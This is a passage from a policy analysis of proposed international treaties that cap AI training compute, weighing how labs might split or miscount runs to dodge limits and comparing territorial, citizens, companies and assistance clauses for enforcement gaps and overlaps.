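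Neither Scher and colleagues nor Miotti would allow this. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the work at the 60 sites would count as a single run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They also treat chips as one cluster if a network joins them for a common task, much as the American rule adds up linked data centres. Miotti bases the limit on the computation needed to develop an AI system, so the number of buildings makes no difference.

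The monitoring threshold in the agreement by Scher and colleagues is a second safeguard. A party must report any run of 10^22 FLOP or more before it starts, and each site's share is more than 80 times that. If G had joined and the lab claimed to be doing 60 separate runs, G would have to hand over 60 sets of training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run on site. They would probably notice that the code was the same.

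A government is more likely to apply a per-site limit in its own law than in a treaty. It might license data centres one at a time or count only the computation on its own soil. Counting only domestic computation would matter if the lab spread its 60 sites over many countries. Suppose 20 of the sites were in states that had joined the treaty. Even if those states counted the whole run and stopped their share of it, the other 40 sites could do all the work in about 56 days instead of 37. Each host would control only part of the run, but R, the lab's home state, could order the lab to stop all of it.

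A lab might also make a run look smaller by how it counts operations. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while most large models train mainly on shorter ones. A lab that had done 1.8 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers might claim that each counted as half a FLOP, which would put the run just below the limit. Scher and colleagues avoid this by converting to 16-bit operations or counting all the operations, whichever gives the higher figure.

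A lab could try stopping just below 10^24 FLOP and then training the same model further. Scher and colleagues would limit this further training to 10^23 FLOP, but their definitions don't make clear whether several smaller rounds would be counted together.

### Gaps and overlaps

Under the territorial clause, no two states have to stop the same computation, because each chip is in only one state. The clause does not cover computation in states that have not joined the treaty.

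The citizens clause does not cover the company, and it creates the messiest overlap in jurisdiction because every party with a citizen on the project would have to investigate. If the lab's team came from 30 countries, up to 30 prosecutors might seek the same logs.

If every state had joined, the companies clause would require three of them to stop the run: G because the chips are there, R because the lab is incorporated there, and H because the parent controls the lab. This overlap is mostly useful, because all three would have to give the same order. Each would need to be fully responsible, as under the Treaty of Almelo, so that none waited for the others.

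The companies clause would still give R no duty if its engineers resigned and joined a company in G that trained a model for itself. The clause might also not cover a joint venture in which the lab held half the shares and nobody clearly had control. The assistance clause covers both cases as long as the people involved are R's nationals or are still in R.

A wider assistance clause would be harder for R to apply. If R were the United Kingdom, a loosely worded ban might require it to stop Arm from licensing its processor designs, because Arm could guess that somebody would use some of the resulting servers for a banned run. Teaching and publishing, which Scher and colleagues include in their list for research, would cause similar trouble for universities. Limiting the clause to assistance given with knowledge of a particular run would remove most of these cases.

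### Narrow or broad?

The case for the territorial clause is that governments could agree on its meaning and check whether others were complying. A data centre is in one country, so nobody has to decide a company's nationality. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. A satellite can't show who owns the company that rents the chips. The host can also keep its promise, because it can cut off the power.

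Supporters of this clause can add that a broader one might drive labs away. A lab that R allows to train in G has no reason to leave R. But if R forbids the lab to train anywhere, the lab might move its registration and then its staff. R would then lose jobs and tax revenue, and the run would still go ahead.

The main argument against the territorial clause is that it works only if nearly every possible host joins. Richardson and colleagues found data centre projects in 123 countries. Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it, and a lab from either of its first two members would have most of the world's chips to choose from. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years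 before another country caught up. If American and Chinese labs could train elsewhere, it would hold for much less time.

The territorial clause also improves enforcement less than it seems to. R can't switch off machines in G, but the companies clause doesn't require R to do so if it is worded as a duty to control the lab. R would fail only if the parent finished the run without the lab, and even then R would not breach a duty to make every reasonable effort.

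The lack of clarity is a fairer objection, since a lab could exploit any single test of nationality. The treaty could avoid most disputes by counting a company as a state's national if it meets any one of several tests, such as incorporation, management or majority ownership. The lab in the example would then be a national of both R and H, and moving its registration would not free R from its duty unless the managers moved too. Some companies would have two or three home states, which is acceptable for a duty to stop a run but would be a nuisance for most other kinds of regulation.

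The broader companies clause would add the most when few states have joined the treaty, because the territorial clause would then restrict members' labs very little. As more host states joined, the difference between the two clauses would shrink, and if every state with large clusters were a member, the territorial clause would cover nearly every run. But the first members would face the greatest pressure to choose the narrower territorial wording, because their labs would have the most places to move to.
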